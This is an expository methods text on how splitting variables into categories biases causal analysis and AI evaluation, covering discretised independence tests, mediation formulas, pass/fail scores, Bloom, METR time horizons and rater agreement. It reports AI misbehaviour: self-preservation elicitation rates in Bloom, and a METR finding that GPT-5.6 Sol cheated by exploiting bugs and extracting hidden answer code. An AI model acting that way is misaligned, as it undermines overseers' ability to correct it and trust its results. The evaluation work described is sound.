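Some auditors have an algorithm learn the causal graph from data instead of drawing it themselves. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge when it finds that the pair is independent given some of the other variables. In the lending example, deprivation and the risk score are independent given debt, so the algorithm should delete the edge between them.

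If the data record debt only as high or low, this independence disappears. Within each half, deprivation and the risk score have a correlation of 0.33. With just 100 cases, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this correlation about nine times in ten, and the algorithm would then keep the edge. A reader of the graph would again conclude that the model uses the neighbourhood directly.

The same thing happens with any three jointly normal variables that all depend on one another, as Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*. If the first and third are independent given the second, they are no longer independent given the categories that replace it, however many categories there are.

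Their remedy is a test that estimates the relations between the original variables from the categories alone. It assumes that the original variables are jointly normal, possibly after an increasing transformation of each. The test first reduces every categorical variable to two states, split at its mean, and counts how often both variables in a pair are high. For normal variables with known cut-points, only one correlation produces any given count. In the lending example, with all three variables split at zero, the counts would be:

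| Pair | Both high | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation and debt | 37.5% | 0.71 |
| Debt and risk score | 40.2% | 0.82 |
| Deprivation and risk score | 34.8% | 0.58 |

If deprivation is related to the score only through debt, the correlation between deprivation and the score should be the product of the other two correlations. The estimate is 0.58, which matches 0.71 × 0.82. The independence can therefore be recovered from the yes-or-no records, even though it seemed not to hold in them. With more variables, the test uses all the estimated correlations to predict each variable from the others. A coefficient of zero in one of these predictions means that the two variables are independent given the rest, and Sun and colleagues derive how far from zero an estimate could fall by chance.

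In simulations, the new test wrongly reported dependence in about 5% of runs, as intended. The usual tests did so much more often, and their error rates rose with the number of cases. The new test needed about 1,000 cases to detect real dependence reliably, especially when at least one of the two tested variables was continuous. With few variables and many cases, the graphs learned using the new test were nearly as accurate as those learned from the original continuous data. However, it missed more true edges than the usual tests in almost every setting. This comparison favours the usual tests because they keep too many edges, and keeping extra edges makes a test less likely to miss true ones.

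Reducing every variable to two states wastes information when the data have more. A pair of variables with three levels each gives a table of nine cells, and every cell carries information about the same correlation, but the 2024 test uses a single count. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, find the correlation that best fits all nine cells. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 cases and three levels per variable, their version kept false alarms near 5% and detected more of the real dependence, with the largest gains in small samples. An auditor whose records have only two states can't expect this improvement, because a two-by-two table has three free proportions and the test needs all of them to estimate two cut-points and a correlation.

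Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization*, extend the idea to rank tests, which include partial correlation tests as a special case and can also give information about hidden variables. They permute the data to obtain the distribution expected by chance, and the test controls false alarms even if some or all variables are categorical.

The tests of Sun and colleagues assume jointly normal variables, which can't represent a response that rises and then falls. Agent C responds this way, referring fewer of the gravest complaints. The tests also concern the original variable, before it is split in two. If the lender's model receives only a "high debt" flag, however, the flag is the mediator, and ordinary adjustment for it is correct.

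### The bias in the causal formula

Ou and Nabi (2026) give the most detailed analysis of split mediators in *Coarsening Bias from Variable Discretization in Causal Functionals*, where they study two formulas. The mediation formula gives the average outcome if everyone had one value of the cause but kept the mediator values they would have had under another. Auditors need this to separate direct from indirect effects. The front-door formula estimates a total effect when the cause and the outcome share an unmeasured confounder. It requires that the whole effect pass through a measured mediator and that nothing unmeasured confound the mediator's relation with either the cause or the outcome.

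Both formulas contain the same integral. For a two-state cause with values a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub>, and background variables c,

$$\theta(c) = \int \mu(m, a_1, c)\, f(m \mid a_0, c)\, dm$$

Here μ is the average outcome at mediator value m when the cause is a<sub>1</sub>, and f is the distribution of the mediator when the cause is a<sub>0</sub>. Estimating a whole distribution is difficult, so analysts often divide the mediator into K bins and use a sum instead:

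$$\theta_h(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k(a_1, c)\, g_k(a_0, c)$$

The share of cases in each bin, g<sub>k</sub>, correctly comes from the cases with a<sub>0</sub>. But μ<sub>k</sub> is the average outcome for the a<sub>1</sub> cases in the bin, which may have different mediator values from the a<sub>0</sub> cases in the same bin.

For the two groups of loan applicants, the formula calculates what the average risk score would be if everyone were in group B but had group A's debts. The model does not use the group, so the answer should be group A's own average, 0. With two bins, the auditor combines group A's shares (69% low, 31% high) with group B's average scores (−0.14 and 1.51) and gets 0.69 × (−0.14) + 0.31 × 1.51 = 0.37, which is the false direct effect again. This effect comes from the formula itself, so it would remain even with data on the entire population.

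Ou and Nabi show that the main part of the error in each bin is the slope of the outcome multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average mediator values. The error is zero if the outcome does not change with the mediator within any bin, or if the mediator has the same distribution in both groups within every bin. Otherwise, it shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the widest bin.

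Their correction keeps the bins but evaluates the outcome at the right place in each:

$$\text{corrected sum} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(a_0, c)\; \mu(\bar{m}_k, a_1, c)$$

where m̄<sub>k</sub> is the average mediator value in bin k for cases with a<sub>0</sub> and background c. For the loan applicants, the auditor would read group B's risk scores at debts of −0.51 and 1.14, which are group A's averages, and get 0.69 × (−0.51) + 0.31 × 1.14 = 0. The correction is exact here because the score rises in a straight line. If the outcome is curved, an error remains, but it shrinks at least with the square of the bin width.

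Ou and Nabi tested this on simulated data in which a background variable C has five values and the outcome depends on the cube of the mediator. The true values below follow from their equations. The errors are those they report for the uncorrected sum when the bins are equally common.

| C | True value | Error, 2 bins | Error, 6 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
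| 0 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 3.39 | 1.56 |

Averaged over C, the true value is 1.56. Two bins add an error of 1.53, nearly doubling the estimate, and six bins still add 0.53. These errors are large, but the simulated cause is also strong, shifting the mediator by one to three standard deviations. A weaker cause would leave smaller differences inside the bins.

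Increasing the sample from 500 to 50,000 cases didn't reduce the bias of the uncorrected estimate. A standard adjustment for errors in the fitted models helped only a little, because it improves the estimate of the binned quantity, which is the wrong quantity. The corrected estimate had almost no bias even with few bins, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

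In real data, the corrected and uncorrected estimates differed little. Ou and Nabi reanalysed 768 stroke patients in Berlin, of whom 588 received care from a mobile stroke unit. The outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6, and the mediator was the time until patients received a clot-dissolving drug. They estimated what the average disability would have been if every patient had received conventional care. With two bins, the uncorrected estimate was 2.07 and the corrected one 2.18, while a method without bins gave 2.16. The three 95% intervals have limited overlap with two bins but largely overlap with three, four or five. Ou and Nabi suggest that the uncorrected estimate did fairly well because the differences inside the two bins had opposite signs and partly cancelled out, which an auditor can't count on.

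The correction requires the original mediator values, both to calculate the average in each bin and to fit the outcome at those averages, so an auditor who has only the labels "high" and "low" can't use it. An auditor who has the original values could also avoid bins altogether by fitting two regressions in sequence, as in the third estimate for the stroke patients. The correction is therefore most useful when a report has to use established categories.

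### When finer bins are enough

Two states are enough to adjust for a confounder if either the cause or the behaviour depends on it only through those two states. Agent B's referrals depend on severity only through whether it is 5 or more, so an auditor can remove all confounding by severity with a split at 5. The same split would work for any agent if the intake office attached a long form to every file rated 5 or more and severity had no other effect on length.

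In other cases, finer bins work well if they become narrower everywhere, including at the extremes, and still contain enough data. Common ways of choosing bins do not guarantee this. Ou and Nabi divided the range from −1.5 to 3.3 into equal bins and extended the first and last to include all values beyond it. Adding bins reduced the bias, but the bias levelled off above zero because the two outer bins remained open-ended. An auditor who divides debts below 50,000 euros ever more finely but keeps a single category for everything above will have the same problem.

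Bins of equal width can get worse with more data. In the simulations, larger samples contained more extreme values, which widened the range and therefore each bin. With three bins, the fullest one held 60% of the cases in samples of 500 and 74.5% in samples of 50,000, and the bias grew. Bins with equal numbers of cases did not have this problem.

If there are no natural categories, Ou and Nabi recommend starting with a few bins, adding more until the estimate stops changing, and using the smallest number that gives a stable result. This is sensible for bins with equal numbers of cases. But if all the cut-points lie within a fixed range, the estimate can settle on a wrong value, so an auditor should also split the outermost categories before trusting the estimate.

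For the referral agent, severity can be divided into ten ratings at most. Comparing complaints with the same rating removes all confounding by severity if the agent and the intake staff respond only to the rating. If the agent reads the complaint itself, two complaints rated 8 can still differ in severity, and the more serious one may have the longer file.

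## What happens when behaviour is scored pass or fail

An auditor can lose information by splitting the outcome into pass and fail, even after leaving every cause, confounder and mediator as measured. Suppose the company that runs the referral agent is choosing between two models. For each test case, an auditor scores the model's misconduct from 1 (trivial) to 10 (grave) and counts any score of 7 or more as a failure. Suppose model P always scores 6, while model Q scores 7 half of the time and 1 otherwise. P has a failure rate of 0% and a mean score of 6, while Q has a failure rate of 50% and a mean of 4. P therefore looks better by failure rate, even though its misconduct is graver on average.

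The company presumably wants the model that does less harm, so the right ranking depends on how harm rises with the score. The failure rate is proportional to average harm only if misconduct scored below 7 does no harm and all misconduct scored 7 or higher does the same amount. Ranking by the mean treats every extra point as adding the same amount of harm, but harm may grow faster at the top of the scale. In the table below, a score of 1 represents one unit of harm, and each further point multiplies the harm by two or by three. The table also adds a model R, which is nearly always harmless but occasionally gets the worst possible score.

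| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Always 6 | 7 or 1, equally often | 10 in one case in 20, otherwise 1 |
| Failure rate | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Mean score | 6 | 4 | 1.45 |
| Average harm if each point doubles it | 32 | 32.5 | 26.6 |
| Average harm if each point trebles it | 243 | 365 | 985 |

If harm doubles with each point, P and Q are practically tied. If it triples, R is by far the most harmful model, although it has the lowest mean and a failure rate of only 5%. Severity can therefore matter more than the mean or the failure rate. An auditor rarely knows how steeply harm rises, but can report the share of cases at each score so that readers can apply their own view of the harm.

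There is a good argument for the failure rate, though. Taking a mean assumes that the step from 2 to 3 on a misconduct scale is as large as the step from 6 to 7, which nobody has shown. A failure rate only requires the auditor to judge correctly whether each case reaches a single threshold. If a complainant suffers a loss or a legal test applies once the score reaches 7, the share of cases at 7 or above has a clear meaning, while the mean may not.

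### From judge scores to a rate

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes this kind of split. An auditor gives Bloom a description of one behaviour, such as an AI system resisting shutdown. Language models then invent scenarios that might provoke the behaviour and play them out with the model under test. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains. The main result, called the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. P would have an elicitation rate of 0 and Q a rate of 0.5.

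Anthropic, which released Bloom, published these rates for 16 models and four behaviours, using three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination. For self-preservation, the rate was 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rate of 0.10 could mean that the other 90% of transcripts contained nothing worrying, or that many of them scored 6. Bloom can also report the average score, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

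Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each to see how much the scores varied. Scenarios with a very high or very low average scored much the same each time, but those with a middling average varied widely. The middling scenarios therefore resembled Q more than P. The scale explains part of this pattern, because scores that average 9.5 out of 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 2, while scores that average 5.5 can have one of 4.5. But middling scenarios don't have to vary, as P shows.

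A cut-point can also exaggerate or hide the effect of a change in the test. In one of the Bloom experiments, researchers instructed a model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. This model scored only about one point higher than an ordinary one when GPT-5 played out the scenarios, but about six points higher when other models did. A one-point rise from 3 to 4 in every transcript would leave the elicitation rate at zero, while a rise from 6 to 7 would take it from 0% to 100%. The judge is also less reliable in the second case, since its scores agree best with human scores at the two ends of the scale.

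Bloom ends a conversation once it has elicited the behaviour or reached the maximum number of turns. This is efficient for measuring how often the behaviour occurs, but the transcript may stop before the worst of the misconduct. An auditor interested in severity should let at least some conversations continue.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>10</sup>. For a 50-token answer, the probability is p<sup>50</sup>.

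| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

Exact match scoring counts only completely correct answers. On the 50-token task, an auditor who used exact match would see almost no ability until per-token accuracy was well above 0.90, and then a steep rise.

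Pass-or-fail scoring was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. They collected tasks on which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric often produced the jump. On arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models improved abruptly with size under exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, but smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, one of which was exact match.

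Wei answered that exact match is often what users care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is not much better than a wild guess. Du and colleagues (2024) added evidence that some jumps don't depend on the metric. On certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a particular level, even with continuous metrics.

The smooth curve and the sharp one can both be correct. If an agent copies ten-digit account numbers and its accuracy per digit rises from 90% to 99%, the share of payments that reach the right account rises from 35% to 90%. Customers would notice this change, so it would be strange to call it a mirage. Accuracy per digit is also useful, because an auditor who tracks it can see the change coming while most payments still fail.

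The pass rate depends on how errors cluster as well as on the average score. If the agent copies 90% of digits correctly, it could put all its errors in one-tenth of the numbers and copy the rest perfectly, or make exactly one error in every number and copy none correctly. The average score alone is therefore compatible with any pass rate from 0% to 90%. To predict one from the other, an auditor needs to look at whole answers as well as single tokens.

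Current benchmarks still use strict pass marks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks and gives partial scores for reaching checkpoints, but it counts a task as complete only if the partial score is exactly 1.00. GPT-5.5 completed the following shares of tasks, grouped by how long annotators expected a human to take:

| Expected human time | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% |
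| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% |

The drop in the success rate from 16.7% to 4.8% at about 137 minutes is weak evidence of a limit there, because it is a drop from four tasks to one and could easily be chance. As for the zero in the last row, the agent may have achieved almost nothing on the 17 longest tasks, or it may have missed a single checkpoint in each. The partial scores would show which, and how close the next model is likely to come.

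### Task scores and time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, uses pass marks to calculate time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model is expected to succeed half of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first convert the result of every run into success or failure. Many tasks have only these two results. The others produce a continuous score, and each has its own cut-point, chosen to represent human performance. For most of the longer software tasks, the cut-point is the target score that the human testers were also trying to reach. For seven eight-hour research tasks, it is the average score of human attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours.

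If the pass mark is the average score of a set of human attempts, some of those attempts must fall below it, unless they all scored the same. An AI agent that scores just below the average gets the same result as one that did nothing.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve for each agent:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\,\beta\big)$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so the agent succeeds half the time when t = h.

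A time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen as the line. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR's researchers chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the success rate halved with every further 100 minutes of task length, the 50% horizon would be 100 minutes and the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes, only about three times shorter. One plausible reason for the wider gap that Kwa and colleagues found is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and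 had mixed results on the rest.

The success rate used to define a time horizon matters to anyone deciding what to delegate. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that some tasks are only worth automating if the success rate is at least 98%. Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. Extrapolating the fitted curve gives a 98% horizon of about one minute, though Kwa and colleagues say that their data can't support confident estimates even at 95%. Still, "a horizon of 100 minutes" would badly mislead a company that needs near-perfect reliability.

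The trend over time is less sensitive to these choices. The doubling time was 207 days for 50% horizons and 204 days for 80% horizons. When Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores, o3, then the newest model, was still above the long-run trend. A pass mark can therefore be adequate for measuring progress even when it is a poor guide to what one system can do.

### When a run passes by cheating

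Pass-or-fail scoring also needs a rule for runs that reach the right result in the wrong way. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

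The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how these runs are scored:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its tasks are too short to give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and two of the estimates are above that limit, as is much of the interval around the third. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

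If an agent honestly succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, honestly fails in 30 and cheats in 40, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the auditor discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure estimates how often the agent does the work as instructed. Counting it as success estimates how often the agent gets the required output by any means, which may matter to someone worried about what a system could do if it ignored its instructions. If the agent cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, discarding those runs removes the hardest tasks and makes the agent look more capable. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

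An auditor can record "solved", "failed" and "cheated" separately instead of scoring every run as pass or fail. The rate of cheating is itself an important finding, and readers can calculate the success rate using whichever rule for counting cheated runs suits their question.

Even without cheating, the scoring rule can affect a pass rate more than the model's behaviour does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that one small model's accuracy on school maths problems went from 23.2% to 56.6% after a change in the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text, although the text was exactly the same. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Before explaining a change in a pass rate, an auditor should therefore check that the definition of a pass has stayed the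 same.

### Estimating the share from all the scores

If a regulator wants the share of cases above a line, the auditor doesn't have to get it by counting. Another way is to fit a distribution to all the scores and calculate how much of it lies above the line. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation s, the share above a cut-point c is

$$P(Y > c) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c - \mu}{s}\right)$$

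where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

Suppose 100 misconduct scores, recorded on a continuous scale, come from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The cut-point of 7 is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the share above it is 9.1%. If the auditor counts the scores above 7, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

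$$\sqrt{\frac{0.091 \times 0.909}{100}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points. If the auditor estimates the mean and standard deviation from the 100 scores and uses the formula, the standard error is

$$\varphi(1.33)\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + 1.33^2/2}{100}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. An auditor would need to count about 163 cases to get the same precision. The improvement comes from the scores of 3, 5 and 6.5, which all help to locate the distribution but look identical in a pass-or-fail record.

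Kyomuhangi, Abeku and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference*, apply the same idea to maps of disease, where health workers often measure something continuous, such as haemoglobin, and record only whether it is below a limit. They cite a proof that, for independent normal observations, splitting the outcome loses at least 36% of the information about the average, the same minimum as for a split cause. At the cut-point of 7 in the example above, the loss is about 68%. They also show that a model of the measurements gives the share below any limit, but a model of the yes-or-no results can't recover the measurements, because those results contain no information about the size of the individual variation.

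The idea also applies to when a system first crosses a limit. An auditor might score an agent after every turn of a long conversation and ask how many conversations reach turn ten without a score of 7. Sauzet (2025), in *Estimation of survival functions for events based on a continuous outcome*, developed a method for the equivalent medical problem, in which patients drop out of the count once a blood value passes a limit. At each point in time, the method fits a skewed normal distribution to the values of the patients who remain. In an example with 98 intensive-care patients, this method gave estimates for all seven points in time, while the usual counting method gave them for at most four because it only works when a patient crosses the limit.

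In Sauzet's simulations, the fitted estimates usually varied less than the counted ones, but they needed at least 20 observations and became less reliable when the limit was far from the average. Their 95% intervals contained the reference value 93% of the time with the limit at the average, but 85% of the time with the limit 1.5 standard deviations higher.

### If the fitted shape is wrong

The extra precision comes from an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and that assumption can be badly wrong. Model Q's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put about 20% of scores at 7 or above (counting everything from 6.5 up), but Q scores 7 in half of its cases.

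Real scores can have a similar shape. Researchers instructed one model to misbehave, and Bloom's automatic report on it put 60% of the transcripts at scores of 1 to 3 and 24% at 7 to 9. If the other 16% scored between 4 and 6, and every score was in the middle of its band, a fitted normal distribution would put only about 15% of the transcripts at 7 or above, instead of the actual 24%.

A milder error can matter a great deal in the tail of the distribution even if it doesn't matter near the middle. Suppose the 100 scores with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 come from a slightly skewed gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The true share above 7 is then about 10%, close to the 9.1% from the normal formula. But the share above 9 is about 1.2%, three times the 0.4% the formula gives.

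Fitting seems to help most in the tail. If the scores really are normal, an auditor who counts 100 cases has about a two-in-three chance of finding none above 9, while the fitted estimate still gives a sensible figure. But with so few cases above 9, auditors can't tell from the data whether the fitted shape is right there. An auditor should plot the scores and report the counted share next to the fitted one. If the two clearly disagree, the count is safer. For rare and grave misconduct, there is no good substitute for running more cases or designing tests that provoke it.

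### Certifying that two versions behave alike

Companies often replace a model with a compressed version, which stores its numbers less precisely and is cheaper to run, and report that it performs as well as the original. Singh's study of these claims covered 1,707 public comparisons of an original model with a compressed one. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right.

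An auditor can certify two versions in the same way as merging two severity ratings, by setting a limit in advance and checking that the difference lies inside it. Singh calls this limit the margin. The number of cases required is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.93\,\sigma_d}{m}\right)^2$$

where m is the margin and σ<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' scores on the same case. The factor 2.93 gives an 80% chance of certifying two versions that really have the same average, with a 5% risk of certifying them when the difference is as large as the margin. Singh uses 2.49 and describes it as giving the same 80%, but the real chance is only about 60%, because random error in either direction can prevent certification. For pass-or-fail scores, σ<sub>d</sub><sup>2</sup> is simply the share of cases on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 12% of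 cases and the margin is two percentage points, the auditor needs about 2,600 cases, compared with Singh's figure of 1,855.

Singh explains how the same formula could work for graded scores but has not tested this. The auditor would have to measure σ<sub>d</sub> for the particular score, pair of models and kind of test, because the published disagreement rates apply only to right-or-wrong answers. The margin would have to be in the units of the score, with a reason for it. And if a judge model gives the scores, its random errors increase the variance:

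$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + 2\sigma_j^2(1 - \rho)$$

Here σ<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of the judge's errors, and ρ is the correlation between its errors on the two versions. The auditor has to estimate these errors by having the judge score the same transcripts several times.

In a constructed example with the misconduct score, the true differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the margin is 0.2 points. With a perfect judge, the auditor needs about 480 cases. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, the auditor needs about 910. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the judge tends to misread a case in the same way both times, the auditor needs about 700.

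Choosing the margin is harder than this calculation. Singh points out that a fraction of a point has no agreed meaning on a scale whose steps may be unequal. A margin for the mean can also let through the change that an auditor should worry about most. Suppose the old version of an agent always scores 1, while the new one scores 10 in one case in 100 and 1 in the rest. The mean rises by 0.09 points, so the two versions would usually pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 and several hundred cases. The auditor could prevent this by adding a second margin, of less than one percentage point, for the share of cases that score 7 or more.

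## Measuring a concept by degree

In the examples so far, every complaint already had a severity rating from 0 to 9. In a real audit, someone has to assign that rating, and it is worth keeping only if two careful people would agree on how a 7 differs from a 5.

### Defining the concept

The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that researchers choose their variables before causal inference begins, and that no causal method can check that choice. For example, it treats "helpfulness" and "helpfulness" in the sense of answering the user's request without adding to the AI provider's legal liability as separate variables. A frank answer to a medical question could score high on the first and low on the second, so two auditors who both report "the effect of helpfulness" may have studied different causes.

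The essay recommends writing the definition in ordinary language and having a judge model apply it. People then label samples to check that the model's labels mean what they should. The essay also recommends publishing the labelling procedure, which it calls more valuable than the code. Anyone who disagrees with the definition can then read a hundred labelled samples and propose a better definition.

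The choice may be subjective, but evidence can still count against it. If the agent treats physical and financial harm very differently at the same severity rating, the definition has merged two things that the auditor should separate. The essay's claim that anyone with the same model can reproduce the measure holds only while that model is available, and companies withdraw old models. Auditors should keep the hand-labelled sample to test a replacement judge.

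For the referral agent, severity could mean "the harm to the complainant if the complaint is true and nobody acts on it for a month". This definition excludes how angry the letter is and how likely the complaint is to be true. It still includes several dimensions, such as how bad the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. If these often diverge, the auditor should rate them separately, as with the parts of oversight.

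### Anchoring the levels

An anchored scale attaches a description to its levels, so that raters compare a complaint with the description instead of a private idea of "quite severe". Here is a constructed one, in which the ratings between the anchors are for complaints that fall between two descriptions:

| Rating | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance only, such as a misspelt name |
| 2 | A small loss that the complainant can absorb, such as a late refund of 20 euros |
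| 4 | A loss that disrupts a month, such as a missed rent payment |
| 6 | A treatable injury, or the loss of several months' income |
| 8 | A lasting injury, or the loss of a home |
| 9 | A threat to life |

Anchors put the ratings in order but don't show how far apart they are. To find out whether the steps are equal, the auditor can ask people who handle complaints whether going from 2 to 4 is as large a change as going from 6 to 8, or compare the ratings with a quantity that has its own unit, such as compensation. If typical compensation is 20 euros at a rating of 2, 800 at 4, 15,000 at 6 and 200,000 at 8, the steps are far from equal in money. The referral rate at each rating is still meaningful, because it uses the ratings only as labels. An average severity is not meaningful, nor is the claim that the agent responds equally strongly to every increase in harm, because both depend on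 the steps being equal.

### Labelling a sample by hand

At least two people should rate the same files independently, without seeing what the agent decided, since knowing that a complaint was referred can make it look more serious than it is. They should also record how sure they are of each rating, and use a separate mark for files that don't contain enough information.

CUB-200-2011, a well-known collection of bird photographs, has this kind of record. For each picture, one annotator noted whether each feature, such as a red wing, was present and how certain they were. Later researchers replaced these labels with a majority vote for each species, so every picture of a species has the same labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets of labels agree in only about 82% of cases, and in about 84%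 of those where the annotator was certain. A feature may be hidden in a given picture, or may differ between males and females. An auditor who gave every billing complaint a severity of 2 would make the same mistake of ignoring differences between individual cases.

The next step is to compare the human ratings with each other and with a judge model's. The percentage of matching labels can be very misleading, because two judges who each call a random 5% of complaints severe would agree on 90.5% of all complaints. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it would be zero here. A weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is better than an ordinary correlation, which can be perfect even if one judge always rates two points higher than the other.

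These statistics also depend on the sample. If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, two judges' ratings have a correlation of 0.8 when the standard deviation of the complaints' true severity is 2, but only 0.5 when it is 1. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem, because its 300 samples of model behaviour deliberately covered a wide range of scores. Even so, the correlation between human and model judges was only 0.14 for deference, compared with 0.60 for guardedness, so a judge model that works for one concept may be nearly useless for another.

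Experts don't always agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how soothing a reply was, but 0.40 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64) for how far it endorsed the user's view. Two judge models reached 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement against the average of the two experts' ratings. As the paper warns, this doesn't show that the models beat the experts, because averaging removes some of the experts' individual errors. For example, if two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.40, those of a third, equally good expert would have a correlation of about 0.48 with their average.

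### Yes-or-no labels compared with rating scales

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) is probably the best evidence for yes-or-no labels. It compared human and model judgements of whether research reports written by AI agents met particular criteria. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (an accuracy score that counts every grade equally), was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with a third grade for partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative.

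But judges agree less often on three grades than on two, even when they are just as good. Suppose two judges' scores follow a normal distribution, and their labels match in 73% of cases when we split the scores at the median. If we divide the same scores into three equal groups, the labels match in only 56%. Almost all of the drop in agreement in *ResearchRubrics* could therefore come from the extra grade, although the grades in that paper may not have been equally common.

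*Autorubric* (2026) found a similar pattern but drew a more cautious conclusion. On four criteria with ordered levels, Gemini 3 Flash chose exactly the right level 44.4% of the time and came within one level 87.3% of the time. Its accuracy on factual criteria was 87%. Because the two sets of criteria asked about different things, *Autorubric* says the data don't support yes-or-no criteria as a universal default. The model also tended to avoid the middle levels. An auditor should check for this, because a ten-point scale is close to binary if the judge uses only the ends.

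The type of label can also change the direction of the errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Jev was too lenient on both sets of yes-or-no criteria but too strict on most sets with ordered levels. The two kinds of sets also differed in subject matter and in the source of the correct labels, so the difference in errors may have another cause.

More levels don't automatically improve agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on three scales. They compared the students' average rating of each item with the models' average:

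| Scale | ICC between students and models |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 |

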